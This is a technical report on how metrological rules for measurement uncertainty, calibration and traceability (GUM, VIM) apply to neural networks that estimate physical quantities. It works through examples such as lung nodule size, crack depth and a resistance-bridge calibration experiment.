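# Measurement uncertainty and traceability for neural network estimators in safety-critical use

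## Measurement results, uncertainty and traceability

Metrology is the science of measurement. Metrologists maintain the units, compare instruments with reference standards, and set the rules for stating how reliable a measurement is. Neural networks now produce many measurements, such as the diameter of a lung nodule from a CT scan or the depth of a crack in a weld from ultrasound echoes. A trained model that outputs the value of a physical quantity is called a learned estimator. Doctors order biopsies and engineers take pipes out of service based on these outputs.

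Suppose a network estimates the size of a nodule as 19 mm and, a year later, as 20 mm. If its estimates are accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the nodule has grown. If they vary by 2 mm from scan to scan, the nodule may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same. The 20 mm figure is therefore of little use without its uncertainty. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, a review from the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) call a measurement without a stated uncertainty incomplete.

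### What a result contains and who sets the rules

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), created in 1997, maintains the rules in two texts, the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (GUM) and the *International vocabulary of metrology* (VIM). It now has eight international member organisations, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the standards bodies ISO and IEC, and the umbrella body for laboratory accreditation.

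According to the introductory part of the GUM, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a measurement result normally consists of a measured value and its uncertainty. The same text describes measurement as an "experimental or computational process", so a number that software computes from a scan can count as a measured value, provided the process includes a comparison with a measurement standard.

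National metrology institutes, such as NPL or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), hold the top-level standards. Accreditation bodies check the calibration and testing laboratories further down the chain. *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports 97 national institutes, 109 accreditation bodies, more than 11,000 accredited calibration laboratories and about 65,000 accredited testing laboratories in the international recognition arrangements. A calibration laboratory must follow the GUM when it puts an uncertainty on a certificate. A testing laboratory must evaluate or at least estimate its uncertainty, and may use other guidance.

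Metrologists do not fully agree on what uncertainty is. In the VIM's third edition, JCGM (2012) defines it as a non-negative parameter that characterises the dispersion of the values attributed to a quantity, "based on the information used". The GUM's 2023 introduction describes it as the doubt that remains after a measurement. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records an attempt to adopt the "doubt" wording in the VIM. About 450 people voted at a webinar in July 2025, and two-thirds favoured the change, but half also wanted more justification for it. The vocabulary group kept the older definition in its draft fourth edition, which went to a vote between April and July 2026 (ISO/IEC, *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*).

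The arithmetic is the same under either wording. The phrase about information matters more for networks, because it makes an uncertainty depend on what the person stating it knew. A developer who has never seen scans from a certain make of scanner cannot have allowed for that scanner's effects.

### The uncertainty of one diameter

The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure, and its definition needs enough detail for the purpose. In JCGM's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, so anyone who measures the rod at 23 °C has to correct for the difference in length. A nodule's "diameter" is vaguer, since it could mean the longest line across one slice or an average over all directions. Missing detail in the definition sets a minimum uncertainty, which metrologists call definitional uncertainty.

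Next comes the measurement model, the mathematical relation that gives the measurand from the input quantities. A very simple one will do for the nodule:

d = r + c

Here r is the network's output and c is a correction for any systematic error. Suppose that r = 20.0 mm and that earlier tests of the network gave c = 0. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Each input needs a standard uncertainty u, which is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation obtains u from statistics on repeated observations. For example, a team might scan the same nodule many times, run the network on every scan, and find that single outputs have a standard deviation of 0.4 mm. A Type B evaluation obtains u from any other information, such as a calibration certificate, a published value, known drift or long experience. If a certificate gives the correction c as 0.0 mm ± 0.6 mm and states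 that the 0.6 mm is twice the standard uncertainty, then u(c) = 0.3 mm, so the correction adds uncertainty even though its value is zero.

The two contributions are independent, so they combine as the root of the sum of squares:

u(d) = √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 mm

Multiplying the standard uncertainty by a coverage factor k gives the expanded uncertainty U. With k = 2, U is 1.0 mm, and the full result is 20.0 mm ± 1.0 mm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the interval from 19.0 to 21.0 mm has a coverage probability of about 95%. Metrologists call this a coverage interval. JCGM advises against calling it a "confidence interval", which has a separate meaning in statistics.

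If the hospital used the same scanner and network in both years, the unknown error in c is the same in both results and cancels in their difference. The standard uncertainty of the difference then comes only from the scatter and is √2 × 0.4 mm, or 0.57 mm. The growth is therefore 1.0 mm ± 1.1 mm (k = 2). The nodule has probably grown, but the interval just includes zero.

### Carrying uncertainty through a formula

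Doctors often want a volume, and the volume inherits its uncertainty from the diameter. The GUM's law of propagation of uncertainty governs the transfer. For a measurand y = f(x₁, …, x_N) with uncorrelated inputs, Bich and Pennecchi (2025), in *Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008 (GUM 1995 with minor corrections)*, give it as:

u²(y) = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u²(xᵢ)

Each partial derivative is a sensitivity, the change in y per unit change in one input. The law replaces the model with a linear approximation near the measured values and adds the squared contributions from the inputs.

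For a spherical nodule the model is V = πd³/6. At d = 20 mm this gives about 4,190 mm³. The sensitivity is πd²/2, or 628 mm³ for every millimetre of diameter, so a standard uncertainty of 0.5 mm in d becomes 314 mm³ in V. Dividing by V gives a simpler rule:

u(V)/V = 3 u(d)/d = 3 × 2.5% = 7.5%

Cubing the diameter triples its relative uncertainty. With k = 2 the volume is uncertain by 15%, although the diameter looked good to 5%.

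The factor of three arises because the formula cubes a single diameter. Suppose the software instead measures three perpendicular axes, each near 20 mm and uncertain by 0.5 mm, and computes V = πabc/6. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the relative uncertainty falls to √3 × 2.5%, about 4.3%. If they share a cause, such as a blurred edge that makes the nodule look wider in every direction, the relative uncertainty is again 7.5%. The full law has extra terms for such correlations, and JCGM warns against omitting them without justification.

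Volume is a cubic function of diameter, so the average volume over all plausible diameters differs from the volume at the average diameter. A linear approximation ignores this difference. The original GUM treated it inconsistently, as Bich (2025) explains in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*, and the committee drafted its first amendment to the text in thirty years. The draft, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), adds half the second derivative times u²(x) to the estimate for each normally distributed input. This correction is a negligible 8 mm³, or 0.2%, for the 20 mm sphere, but 3% for a 5 mm nodule with the same 0.5 mm uncertainty.

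GUM Supplement 1 describes an alternative, the Monte Carlo method, which does not need a linear approximation of the model. The user assigns a probability distribution to each input. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the model on those values, and repeats this perhaps a million times. The results approximate the distribution of the measurand. Their mean is the estimate, their standard deviation is the standard uncertainty, and the range that holds the middle 95% is a coverage interval. JCGM treats this method as the reference for checking the law of propagation of uncertainty. The table compares the two for a normally distributed diameter with u(d) = 0.5 mm, using the 95% factor of 1.96 instead of the rounded value of 2.

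| Diameter | Volume | Relative standard uncertainty (linear law) | 95% interval, linear law | 95% interval, propagated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 4,189 mm³ | 7.5% | 3,573 to 4,805 mm³ | 3,603 to 4,835 mm³ |
| 5 mm | 65 mm³ | 30% | 27 to 104 mm³ | 34 to 112 mm³ |

The choice of method makes little difference for the large nodule, but for the small one, the linear law gives an interval with both ends too low.

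Monte Carlo suits neural networks because it only requires running the model repeatedly, however complicated the model is. It is less familiar in practice than the linear law. Klauenberg and colleagues surveyed 24 European courses for laboratory staff and found that 23 taught the linear law and 8 taught Monte Carlo. Both methods propagate the uncertainty of the inputs through the model but do not account for error in the model itself, which is a serious limitation for neural networks.

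### How a learned model differs from a textbook one

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It is trained on examples, in this case scans of nodules, each labelled with a diameter that somebody has already determined. A program runs a scan through the formula, compares the output with the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the difference. It goes through all the examples many times. Developers track the errors on a separate set of scans not used to adjust the weights. When those errors stop falling, they end the training and freeze the weights.

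The frozen network then replaces the formula πd³/6. Adel and colleagues treat it as serving as a measurement model. Lanza, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for metrology in manufacturing*, likewise read the VIM's definition as broad enough to include machine learning, though metrologists still dispute whether the GUM covers learned models. Networks are attractive because no textbook formula converts half a million pixel values into the diameter of a nodule. Lanza and colleagues cite a turbine-blade inspection in which a commercial machine-learning tool reduced the mean deviation in measured pores from 188 µm to 36 µm.

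The sphere formula follows from geometry and holds for a sphere of any size. It can still mislead, because real nodules are not spheres, but anyone can see that assumption and test it. No one can read a network's assumptions from its weights in the same way. Both the network's relation between scan and diameter and the evidence for its accuracy depend on the examples. Suppose the developers trained it on nodules between 4 and 30 mm from two makes of scanner. Given a 60 mm mass, or a scan from a third make whose software sharpens edges, the network still outputs a diameter in the usual format. That diameter may be right, but the training gives no reason to expect it to be.

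A network can overfit, meaning it reproduces accidental features of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lanza and colleagues add that even a minor software update or a small shift in a sensor's calibration can alter results. Adel and colleagues point out that image changes too slight for a person to see can change a network's output.

The uncertainty budget for a learned estimator therefore needs to include model uncertainty, which the nodule calculation left out. This uncertainty arises because the network only approximates the true relation between scan and diameter. The propagation methods handle input uncertainty, which arises because the scanner's measurements are imperfect.

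Machine-learning researchers have their own division of uncertainty, into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data. For example, two scans of one patient, taken minutes apart, differ in their pixel values, and more training data would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the model. Many settings of the weights fit the training examples about equally well but give different predictions on unfamiliar scans, and more examples would narrow the differences. Adel and colleagues attribute aleatoric uncertainty to the input data and epistemic uncertainty to the statistical model, and argue that the epistemic part is often larger for learned models than for physics-based ones.

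The aleatoric and epistemic categories match the metrological terms only roughly. For instance, researchers usually count random errors in the training labels as aleatoric, but those errors are not part of the input uncertainty of a new scan. The categories also do not correspond to Type A and Type B, which classify uncertainty contributions by how they were evaluated, regardless of origin. If a team estimates a network's systematic error from fifty repeated scans of a test object, the remaining uncertainty about that error is epistemic, but the evaluation is Type A.

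### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" causes more confusion between metrologists and AI researchers than any other. Members of the GUM working group held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and according to JCGM's record, one of their main conclusions was that the two fields need a shared terminology.

In metrology, calibration compares an instrument with references, and JCGM defines it as a two-step operation. To calibrate a network that measures nodules, a laboratory would first scan objects of known diameter and record the network's outputs beside the reference values, with the uncertainties of both. It would then use that record to convert any later output into a diameter with an uncertainty. The correction c in the earlier example and its uncertainty of 0.3 mm come from such a calibration.

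In machine learning, a network is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives a 95% interval for each of 1,000 diameters, about 950 of those intervals should contain the label. This report calls this property "probability calibration" and uses "calibration" alone only in the metrological sense.

A network can have either property without the other. If the radiologists who labelled the training and test scans all traced nodules 1 mm too wide, the network would learn to do the same. Its 95% intervals could still contain the labels 95% of the time, so its probability calibration would be perfect even though its diameters were on average 1 mm too large. Only a comparison with something other than the radiologists' tracings would reveal the error. Conversely, a laboratory can calibrate a steel ruler very well, although the ruler gives no probabilities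 with its readings.

Learned algorithms can also be used in metrological calibration. Thermocouples, which turn temperature into a voltage, drift when kept at high temperatures. Adel and colleagues describe a thermocouple developed by NPL with a small metal ingot inside. When the ingot melts, the indicated temperature levels off, and the gap between that plateau and the metal's known melting point shows how far the device has drifted. A learned model with a few interpretable parameters now finds the onset of melting, which staff used to find by eye, and attaches an uncertainty to it.

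### Traceability

The melting point is useful because it connects the thermocouple to the international temperature scale. The general term for such a connection is metrological traceability. JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability*, the VIM's entry on the term, defines it as a property of a measurement result. A result is traceable if it can be related to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty.

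For the nodule, a chain might run from the definition of the metre through a laser at a national institute, the machine that measures a test sphere, and a scan of that sphere to the network's output. Every link needs a record and an uncertainty. If the measurement model has several inputs, the chain has a branch for each, and JCGM asks for effort on each branch in proportion to that input's contribution to the result. The size of the scanner's image elements is one such input, and a 1% error in it causes a 1% error in every diameter.

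Traceability is a property of measurement results, so a neural network cannot itself be traceable. The same software may give traceable diameters at a hospital that has calibrated it on its own scanner and untraceable ones at a hospital that has not. A link to a national metrology institute does not by itself make a result traceable. Under NIST policy, other organisations are responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results.

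JCGM notes that traceability ensures neither an adequate uncertainty nor the absence of mistakes. A diameter of 20 mm ± 8 mm can have a faultless traceability chain and still be useless for detecting 1 mm of growth. Understating the uncertainty is a worse problem, because leaving out a substantial contribution can break the chain. A laboratory makes this omission if it carefully documents its scanner and test spheres but enters nothing for model uncertainty.

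Training a neural network does not create a traceability chain. Some information about size passes from the labels into the weights, but if nobody recorded how the labellers obtained their values and how uncertain those values were, there is no documented link to the metre. Calibration after training must then provide that link, using reference values independent of the labels.

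## Defining the quantity and finding reference values for it

A calibration compares a network's outputs with reference values, so both must be values of the same quantity. If a developer trained the network on longest diameters and a laboratory checks it against average diameters, the difference between the two definitions will look like a fault in the network. The first task is therefore to define the measurand in enough detail that two people working separately would measure the same quantity.

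### Stating the measurand

Some lung nodules have spiculations, thin spikes that run from the body of the nodule into the surrounding tissue. Take a nodule with a round body 20 mm across and spikes 3 mm long on all sides. Its longest diameter is 20 mm without the spikes and 26 mm with them. The effect on volume depends on how the reader draws the outline. Ten spikes, each 1 mm thick, hold about 24 mm³ of tissue, less than 1% of the body's 4,190 mm³, so including them barely changes the volume if the outline follows every spike. A smooth outline drawn through the tips encloses 9,200 mm³, more than twice the volume of the body.

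A checkable definition might be the longest straight line within the body of the nodule, excluding spiculations, in any horizontal slice of a scan taken with the lungs full. It would also need a rule for locating the blurred edge, such as the point where the brightness is halfway between that of the nodule and that of the lung. The definition specifies full lungs for the same reason that the steel rod's length is specified at 20 °C. In its guidance *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022), FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, lists breathing motion and changes in lesion shape among the sources of error, and asks manufacturers to describe the measurand and its units.

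The size of a flaw in metal also needs a careful definition. A crack that runs 5 mm into a pipe wall, at 30° from the perpendicular, reaches only 4.3 mm below the surface. An engineer needs the 4.3 mm figure to work out how much sound wall remains. A pore 0.8 mm long and 0.2 mm wide has a diameter of 0.8 mm if diameter means its longest dimension, but 0.32 mm if it means the diameter of a sphere of equal volume. A good definition leaves little to judgement. For steps in small steel moulds, *Modeling the systematic behavior at the micro and nano length scale* (Quagliotti, 2021) defines height as the distance between the two levels at which the most measured points lie, a rule that a computer can apply.

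### When expert readers disagree

JCGM treats definitional uncertainty as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of a given measurand. In medical imaging, it often appears as disagreement between readers.

Suppose a team tells its radiologists only to "measure the diameter". For one nodule, half of them leave out the spikes and report 20 mm, and the other half include them and report 23 mm. A network trained on such labels to minimise squared error will predict about 21.5 mm, which is wrong under either definition. Collecting ten times as many labels would make the 21.5 mm average more precise, but the two groups would still differ by 3 mm because the instruction allows both definitions.

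If every value from 20 to 23 mm is equally reasonable, a Type B evaluation divides the half-width of that range by √3:

u = 1.5/√3 = 0.87 mm

Combining this with the 0.5 mm from the earlier nodule example gives a combined standard uncertainty of √(0.5² + 0.87²) = 1.0 mm. The expanded uncertainty rises from 1.0 to 2.0 mm.

Only a better definition reduces this contribution. If the team excludes spikes from the definition and has its radiologists measure the scans again, most of the 0.87 mm may disappear. The team cannot keep using the old labels as they are, because half of them are values of a different quantity under the new definition.

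Readers also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as fatigue, slips and noisy images. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which treats human labelling as a form of measurement, contrasts research that handles wrong labels as noise around a true answer with research that doubts whether each item has one true label. One model it reviews, GLAD, jointly estimates each item's difficulty and each annotator's ability. A team can separate reader error from disagreement over the definition more directly by having its readers measure the same scans again under a stricter written definition. The disagreement that disappears was mostly definitional, while the rest is mostly reader error, and averaging over more readers reduces the random part of that error.

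When experts supply the reference values, the team has to keep their individual readings. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that agreement between two of three experts means something very different from agreement among all three, yet common practice gives both cases the same label and treats it as certain.

The GUM assumes that definitional uncertainty is negligible beside the other components. *Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models* (Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues, 2025) extends this assumption to the uncertainty of a learned model, because the developer does not choose the relation between inputs and output. It is safer to treat definitional and model uncertainty separately, since they have different remedies. In one example from the paper, a network estimates an electrical resistance between 100 and 5,000 Ω. Enlarging the dataset from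 5,000 to 490,000 examples cut its typical error from about 84 Ω to 17 Ω. More data helped because resistance has a precise definition, so the error came from the model. Adding more ambiguous nodule labels would not reduce the 3 mm gap.

### Setting a target uncertainty

The level of detail needed depends on the decision the number will inform. JCGM's *target measurement uncertainty* entry defines the target as an upper limit on uncertainty, chosen according to the intended use. Eurachem's *Setting and using Target Uncertainty in Chemical Measurement* (2015), a guide for analytical laboratories, gives two examples. A test of gold content needs a low uncertainty because gold is expensive, and a blood glucose test needs one low enough to detect values that differ from those of healthy people.

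The calculation starts from the smallest difference that would change the decision. If a doctor wants to detect 1 mm of growth between two scans, the expanded uncertainty of the difference must be at most 1 mm. With k = 2 and independent errors:

2 × √2 × u ≤ 1 mm, so u ≤ 0.35 mm

The earlier nodule example had a scatter of 0.4 mm and just missed this target, so its interval for growth included zero. The target covers only errors that differ between the two scans, because an error that is the same in both cancels.

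A decision about a single result is more demanding. Suppose that cracks deeper than 4 mm are dangerous and a plant repairs every crack measured at 3 mm or more. The 1 mm margin has to cover the expanded uncertainty, so u can be at most 0.5 mm, and it must include every contribution, including systematic error and definitional uncertainty. If the definition alone contributed 0.87 mm, no network could meet the target, and the plant would have to define crack depth more precisely before paying for more data.

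A target is hard to judge unless it is tied to a decision. Angrisani and colleagues simply assume a target of 1% in both of their examples. The FDA gives the example of a specification of less than 10% bias for lesions of 3 to 20 mm. At 20 mm, that permits an error of nearly 2 mm in diameter, or about a third in volume. This could be acceptable for tracking growth on one scanner, where a constant bias cancels, but not for a biopsy rule where a 1 mm difference can change the decision.

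### Where reference values come from

Once the measurand and the target are fixed, the laboratory needs objects or cases whose values it knows well enough. The options differ in their main source of uncertainty and in where their traceability chain ends.

| Source of the reference value | Main uncertainty | Where the chain ends |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated artefact, such as a steel sphere | Certificate value, wear, imperfect shape | The metre, through the laboratory that measured it |
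| Physical phantom | Size of the inserts, and the difference between phantom and patient | The metre, if a calibrated instrument measured the inserts |
| Digital phantom | Almost none in size, but possibly a lot in the simulated imaging | The values chosen for the simulation |
| Destructive sectioning | Cuts that miss the deepest point, distortion of the specimen | The metre, through the microscope's scale |
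| Better instrument | That instrument's own uncertainty, and any difference in what it responds to | The metre, through its calibration |
| Expert consensus | Scatter between readers, shared habits, vague definitions | The readers' agreed procedure |

**Artefacts** usually provide the reference values with the smallest uncertainty, but JCGM's *reference material* entry restricts calibration to materials with assigned values. A plastic ball of unknown size can show how much a network's output scatters, but not whether the output is too high. According to Quagliotti, small artefacts are expensive, age quickly, have manufacturing defects and are hard to find at the smallest sizes, so users extrapolate from larger ones. Quagliotti also describes a comparison of sixteen optical instruments from thirteen laboratories. Most laboratories understated their uncertainty, commonly because they based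 it on repeatability, and a few overstated it after using unsuitable artefacts.

**Phantoms** are physical or digital objects with known properties. A digital phantom's size is exact because a programmer chose it, so it is good for checking that software does its arithmetic correctly. It involves no real scanner, so it cannot link a patient's scan to the metre unless somebody has validated the simulation. Angrisani and colleagues used this kind of reference for their network that estimates resistance. They computed the voltages from the circuit equation, added noise, and calibrated the network against the resistances they had put in. They then tried it on a real circuit.

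**Sectioning** means cutting the part open and measuring the flaw under a microscope. Its uncertainty depends on the spacing of the cuts relative to the size of the flaw. With cuts 1 mm apart, the nearest cut can miss the deepest point by up to 0.5 mm. A 0.5 mm miss underestimates the depth by 0.5% for a half-elliptical crack 10 mm long and 3 mm deep, and by 13% for one 2 mm long and 1 mm deep. Sectioning also destroys the specimen, so nobody can scan it again after a software update. A surgically removed nodule is no longer in an inflated lung, and its size may have changed.

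**A better instrument** avoids the need to destroy the part. Quagliotti compared three kinds of optical microscope with a calibrated stylus, which traces a surface by touch, and treated the differences as systematic errors to correct. For step height, the deviations depended on the type of microscope and on the magnification, which each operator had chosen freely. A reference value obtained this way is therefore specific to the instrument settings as well as to the part.

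**Expert consensus** is often the only reference available for a living patient. FDA accepts consensus values from collaborative experimental work as reference values, but notes that when the true value is unknown, it is possible to evaluate only a systematic difference from the accepted value, not bias. If single readers scatter by 1.5 mm, the average of nine has a random uncertainty of 0.5 mm, but averaging does not reduce the error from a habit that all nine share. *Position*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that all "ground truth" data are human constructions that depend on choices that often go unreported.

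*What metrological traceability is and what it is not!* (Theodorsson, 2022) includes the definition of an SI unit and the certified value of a reference material among the permitted end points of a traceability chain. JCGM also permits a measurement procedure. A detailed reading protocol might qualify as one if a laboratory had established its uncertainty. Diameters obtained under that protocol would then be comparable with each other, but their link to the metre would still need separate evidence. A consensus reached by majority vote among radiologists without a protocol provides neither this comparability nor a link to the metre.

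### From phantom to patient

A sphere in a phantom with an excellent certificate may still be a poor guide to how a network performs on patients. Laboratory medicine has dealt with a similar problem for years. Manufacturers calibrate blood analysers with processed materials, and an analyser may respond differently to these than to fresh blood. The materials therefore need to be commutable. In *Understanding and Implementing Commutability*, Miller (2019) explains that the same amount of the measurand must produce the same response in the reference material as in a patient's sample, across different measuring systems.

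*Commutability of certified reference materials* (2018), a report from the Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM), presents two ways to assess commutability. One compares the bias found on the reference material with the bias found on clinical samples. The other checks whether different procedures agree on clinical samples after they are calibrated with the material.

Both can be applied to imaging. Suppose a hospital measures phantom spheres and patients' nodules with both the network and a careful manual protocol. The network reads 0.2 mm higher than the protocol on the spheres and 1.2 mm higher on the nodules. The difference in bias is 1.0 mm, so a correction derived from the spheres would remove 0.2 mm and leave the network reading 1.0 mm higher than the protocol on the nodules. To apply the calibration check, the hospital would correct several networks with the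 same phantom and see whether their measurements then agreed on the same patients.

Both tests are practical because they don't require the true size of a living patient's nodule, but without it they can't show which procedure is right. Two networks trained on the same radiologists' labels may agree closely on patients and still share an error, so the comparison should include a procedure that is not based on those labels.

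Phantom tests are a particular concern for networks. A typical phantom might hold smooth spheres in uniform foam, without blood vessels or breathing motion. A network trained on patient data may rely on textures that the foam lacks, or it may perform unusually well on the clean edges, so its error could be larger or smaller on the phantom than on patients. FDA describes phantoms as simplifications that may not fully reflect clinical performance, and it expects uncertainty to be greater in clinical use than in a controlled test.

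If the test fails, Camara, Cas and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendations for assessing commutability part 3*, advise checking the calibration model before attributing the failure to the material. The hospital might have corrected by a constant amount when the error grows with size. If the model is sound, the hospital can build a more realistic phantom or accept a larger uncertainty. If the phantom's correction could be off by up to 1.0 mm in either direction, it adds a standard uncertainty of 1.0/√3 = 0.58 mm, which alone exceeds a target of 0.5 mm.

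Commutability also depends on both the material and the measurement procedure. Camara and colleagues consider a material fit for purpose only for the measuring systems on which someone has demonstrated its commutability. A retrained network is in effect a new measuring system, so a phantom that was commutable for the old version needs to be tested again with the new one.

### Where traceability attaches

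Researchers disagree about what makes a network's output traceable to the metre, even when good reference values are available. Some say it is the instruments that supply the network's inputs, some the training labels, and some a calibration of the finished network.

Adel and colleagues at NPL write that it should be possible to trace a neural network's inputs back to a physical measuring device, although the network itself is not one. This agrees with JCGM's advice that each input quantity in a measurement model should itself be traceable. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) widens the term "traceability chain" to include data that pass through several processing steps. If the uncertainty of a network's output has been evaluated, the output can then be used as an input to the next model in the chain.

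Traceable inputs are enough for the formula πd³/6 because geometry guarantees that the formula is correct, but a network has no such guarantee. Suppose a hospital's scanner has a flawless calibration record, but faulty training has left the network adding 3 mm to every diameter. Every output would be wrong even though the inputs are traceable. Propagating the scanner's uncertainty through the network would not reveal the 3 mm offset, because propagation leaves out the model's own error. A traceability chain through the inputs alone therefore establishes one contribution to the output's uncertainty, but not that the output is correct. Adel and colleagues also require an allowance for model uncertainty, including the part caused by uncertain training values.

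Traceable inputs are not always necessary. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025) gives the example of a balance with an unknown offset. The user places a standard mass on it, notes the difference between the reading and the mass, and subtracts that difference from later readings. This requires no traceable value for any part inside the balance. Any error in the standard mass passes into every later weighing, so the uncertainty budget must include the uncertainty of the mass. A hospital could likewise calibrate its scanner and network as one unit. That calibration would no longer be valid if the hospital replaced the scanner, whereas knowing the input uncertainties would help it estimate the effect of the change.

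In factories, a model's inputs often have no traceability chain. Schmitt (2024), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, describes "virtual measurements", in which a model predicts a part's dimensions from production data because physically inspecting every part costs too much. Some of the shop-floor sensors are uncalibrated, but Schmitt argues that the predictions' uncertainty is equivalent to that of a physical measurement. The model learned from physically measured parts, so any traceability to the metre must come from those measurements, which serve as the training labels. Lanza and colleagues, who also stress the labels, write that most machine-learning models treat training data as free of error and that this undermines traceability.

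Training resembles calibration because both fit a relation to pairs of readings and known values. A laboratory that fits a straight line to twenty reference points can calculate the uncertainty of the slope and intercept. A large network, however, can overfit, so someone still has to check its outputs on examples outside its training data.

Schmitt's probabilistic model does not remove this need. If the reference instrument read 10 µm high on every training part, the model would learn to predict 10 µm high, and neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part of its uncertainty would grow. The claimed equivalence holds only if the labels have no common error or if somebody adds the uncertainty of that error separately. Repeated training has the same limitation. Lanza and colleagues describe a study of moulded parts in which a network was retrained several times to capture variation in the operators'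 annotations. This shows how the operators differ, but it does not reveal an error they all make.

Angrisani and colleagues treat the finished network much like an instrument and compare its outputs with reference values. If the developer withholds the training data, an accredited calibration centre can assemble its own dataset. Zeuner and Couvreur (2025), of the Swiss metrology institute METAS, similarly argue in *Metrological AI Reliability Verification* that a result to which AI contributed should be traceable and as good as one from a classical instrument. Their testing scheme is still under development.

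This approach fits JCGM's definition best, because it tests the number that people will use, and it would have caught the network that adds 3 mm. It still depends on the reference values. In their second example, Angrisani and colleagues estimate the output of a power plant and take their reference values from a public dataset, without detailed information on the instruments used to collect it. Their comparison shows how far the network deviates from the dataset, but it cannot make the result traceable to the watt. They also keep input uncertainty in the budget and propagate it through the network by Monte Carlo.

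### Bias shared by training and test labels

Developers usually split one collection of labelled scans into a training part and a test part, so the same readers label both. Let T be a nodule's true diameter, b a bias that all the readers share, and s a reader's random error. The network learns the bias along with the size and adds a random error m of its own:

label = T + b + s

output = T + b + m

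output − test label = m − s

The bias has cancelled, just as the error in the correction c cancelled when the same scanner and network measured a nodule twice.

Suppose b is 1.0 mm, as in the earlier example of radiologists who traced every nodule too wide, and the standard deviations of m and s are 0.3 mm and 0.8 mm. The test would give a typical error of √(0.3² + 0.8²) = 0.85 mm, but the real typical error is √(1.0² + 0.3²) = 1.04 mm. If the team averages two readers for each test label, the measured error falls to 0.64 mm while the real error stays at 1.04 mm. For a 5 mm nodule, the shared 1 mm error makes the estimated volume 73% too large.

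The test can also rank the wrong network first. A network with the same random error and no bias would score √(1.0² + 0.3² + 0.8²) = 1.32 mm against these labels, which is worse than the biased network's score. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* describes a related effect for medical classifiers, in which scoring against merged labels favours models that match those labels over models that express realistic uncertainty.

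A small set of independent reference values is enough to reveal a bias in the network's estimates. If the differences between the network and an independent method have a standard deviation of 1 mm, measuring 25 nodules gives the mean difference with a standard uncertainty of 1 mm/√25 = 0.2 mm. A bias of 1 mm would be five times that uncertainty.

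## Calibrating a trained network against reference values

The mean error over twenty-five independent reference values can reveal a bias that affects every nodule equally, but it can hide a bias that changes with size. If a network overestimates the diameters of small nodules by 1 mm and underestimates those of large ones by 1 mm, its mean error is close to zero even though nearly all its diameters are wrong.

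Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, gives the example of two learned thermometers that both pass the usual accuracy tests but disagree by an amount that varies with temperature. In physical measurement, such a disagreement counts as a failure rather than noise. Žliobaitė's case study, on temperature estimated from sensor data, found such systematic differences between models of comparable accuracy. A laboratory therefore needs a calibration curve that relates a network's output to the reference value at many points across the range, and it needs a new curve after each retraining.

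### The procedure

A frozen network gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so running one input thirty times would show no spread at all. The 2025 method of Angrisani and colleagues varies the inputs instead:

1. Train the network, and hold out or collect separate calibration data that cover the same range and conditions as the intended use.
2. For each reference value, take 30 different sets of inputs and run the network on each.
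3. Compare the mean of the 30 outputs with the reference value to get the bias, and use their spread to get a standard uncertainty.
4. Fit a straight line through the results for all reference values, and use it to correct later outputs.
5. Give each later output the uncertainty found at that point of the range.
6. If the bias or the uncertainty misses the target, use better instruments to collect the training data, add more data or refine the training, and then calibrate again.

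Developers normally judge a network by its mean squared error. Angrisani and colleagues do not accept this as an uncertainty because it is an average over the whole dataset, and each measurement result needs its own uncertainty.

In principle, a laboratory may calibrate with the validation data from training. This is risky because developers choose a network's settings by its score on those data, so its errors on them tend to be smaller than on new cases. The same problem arises when a team repeats step 6 with one calibration set until the network passes. Using a fresh set for the final calibration avoids this problem in both cases.

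### The resistance experiment

The team tested the procedure on the resistance problem mentioned earlier, which has a known answer. In a bridge circuit, an unknown resistor R_X is connected to three known ones, R_a, R_b and R_c. A supply provides a voltage V_CC, and a meter reads the voltage V_0 between two points of the circuit. The textbook formula is:

R_X = R_c × q/(1 − q), where q = V_0/V_CC + R_b/(R_a + R_b)

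The network had to estimate R_X from the same five inputs, with a target uncertainty of 1%. The first training set contained 50 resistances from 100 to 5,000 Ω, spaced 100 Ω apart. For each one, the team drew 100 random combinations of the other resistors and the supply voltage, computed V_0, and added noise of 1 mV, which gave 5,000 instances. The trained network had a mean squared error of 6,999.2 Ω², or a root-mean-square error of about 84 Ω.

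To calibrate the network, the team generated 30 new combinations at each of the 50 resistances. At many resistances the standard uncertainty was close to the 1% limit, and the team judged that the network had missed its target. They then reduced the spacing of the training resistances from 100 Ω to 1 Ω, which gave 490,000 training instances, and trained a new network. The new network had a mean squared error of 304.1 Ω², a typical error of 17 Ω, and met the target on the same calibration data.

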